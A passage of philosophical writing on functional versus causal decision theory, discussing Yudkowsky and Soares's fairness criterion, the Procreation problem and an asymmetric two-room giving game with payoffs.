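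Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a way to make the comparison fairer in a footnote. They say that Fiona's result in a game that punishes acting like Fiona should be compared with Carl's result in a game that punishes acting like Carl. In Procreation, the matching test would give each agent a father who follows her own theory. The FDT agent still gets 40, but the CDT agent's father stays childless, so she never exists and gets 0. FDT therefore loses by 60 if both agents have an FDT father and wins by 40 if each agent's father shares her theory. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for translating problems in this way.

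Procreation is a problem for FDT only if the graph has an arrow to the father's choice. Without that arrow, the FDT agent stays childless and also gets 100. Whether the arrow exists is the same question as in the near-twin case, because the father was a different person with different memories.

Even in a problem that treats everyone alike, a follower of FDT may earn less than she could have by committing in advance. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers changing only what agents with her own observations do, while someone who commits beforehand can also decide what her copies do in other positions. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT gives agents the best disposition for any fair problem. For example, Ann and Ben, in separate rooms, can each keep a small sum or give it up so that the other receives a larger one. If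 the graph has separate output nodes for the two rooms and no arrow between them, they keep $100 and $120, an average of $110. If they had chosen one policy before learning who would be in which room, they would both have given, and would have received $400 and $300, an average of $350. With an arrow between the two nodes, they could get the larger sums, but equation (4) doesn't specify whether to draw one.
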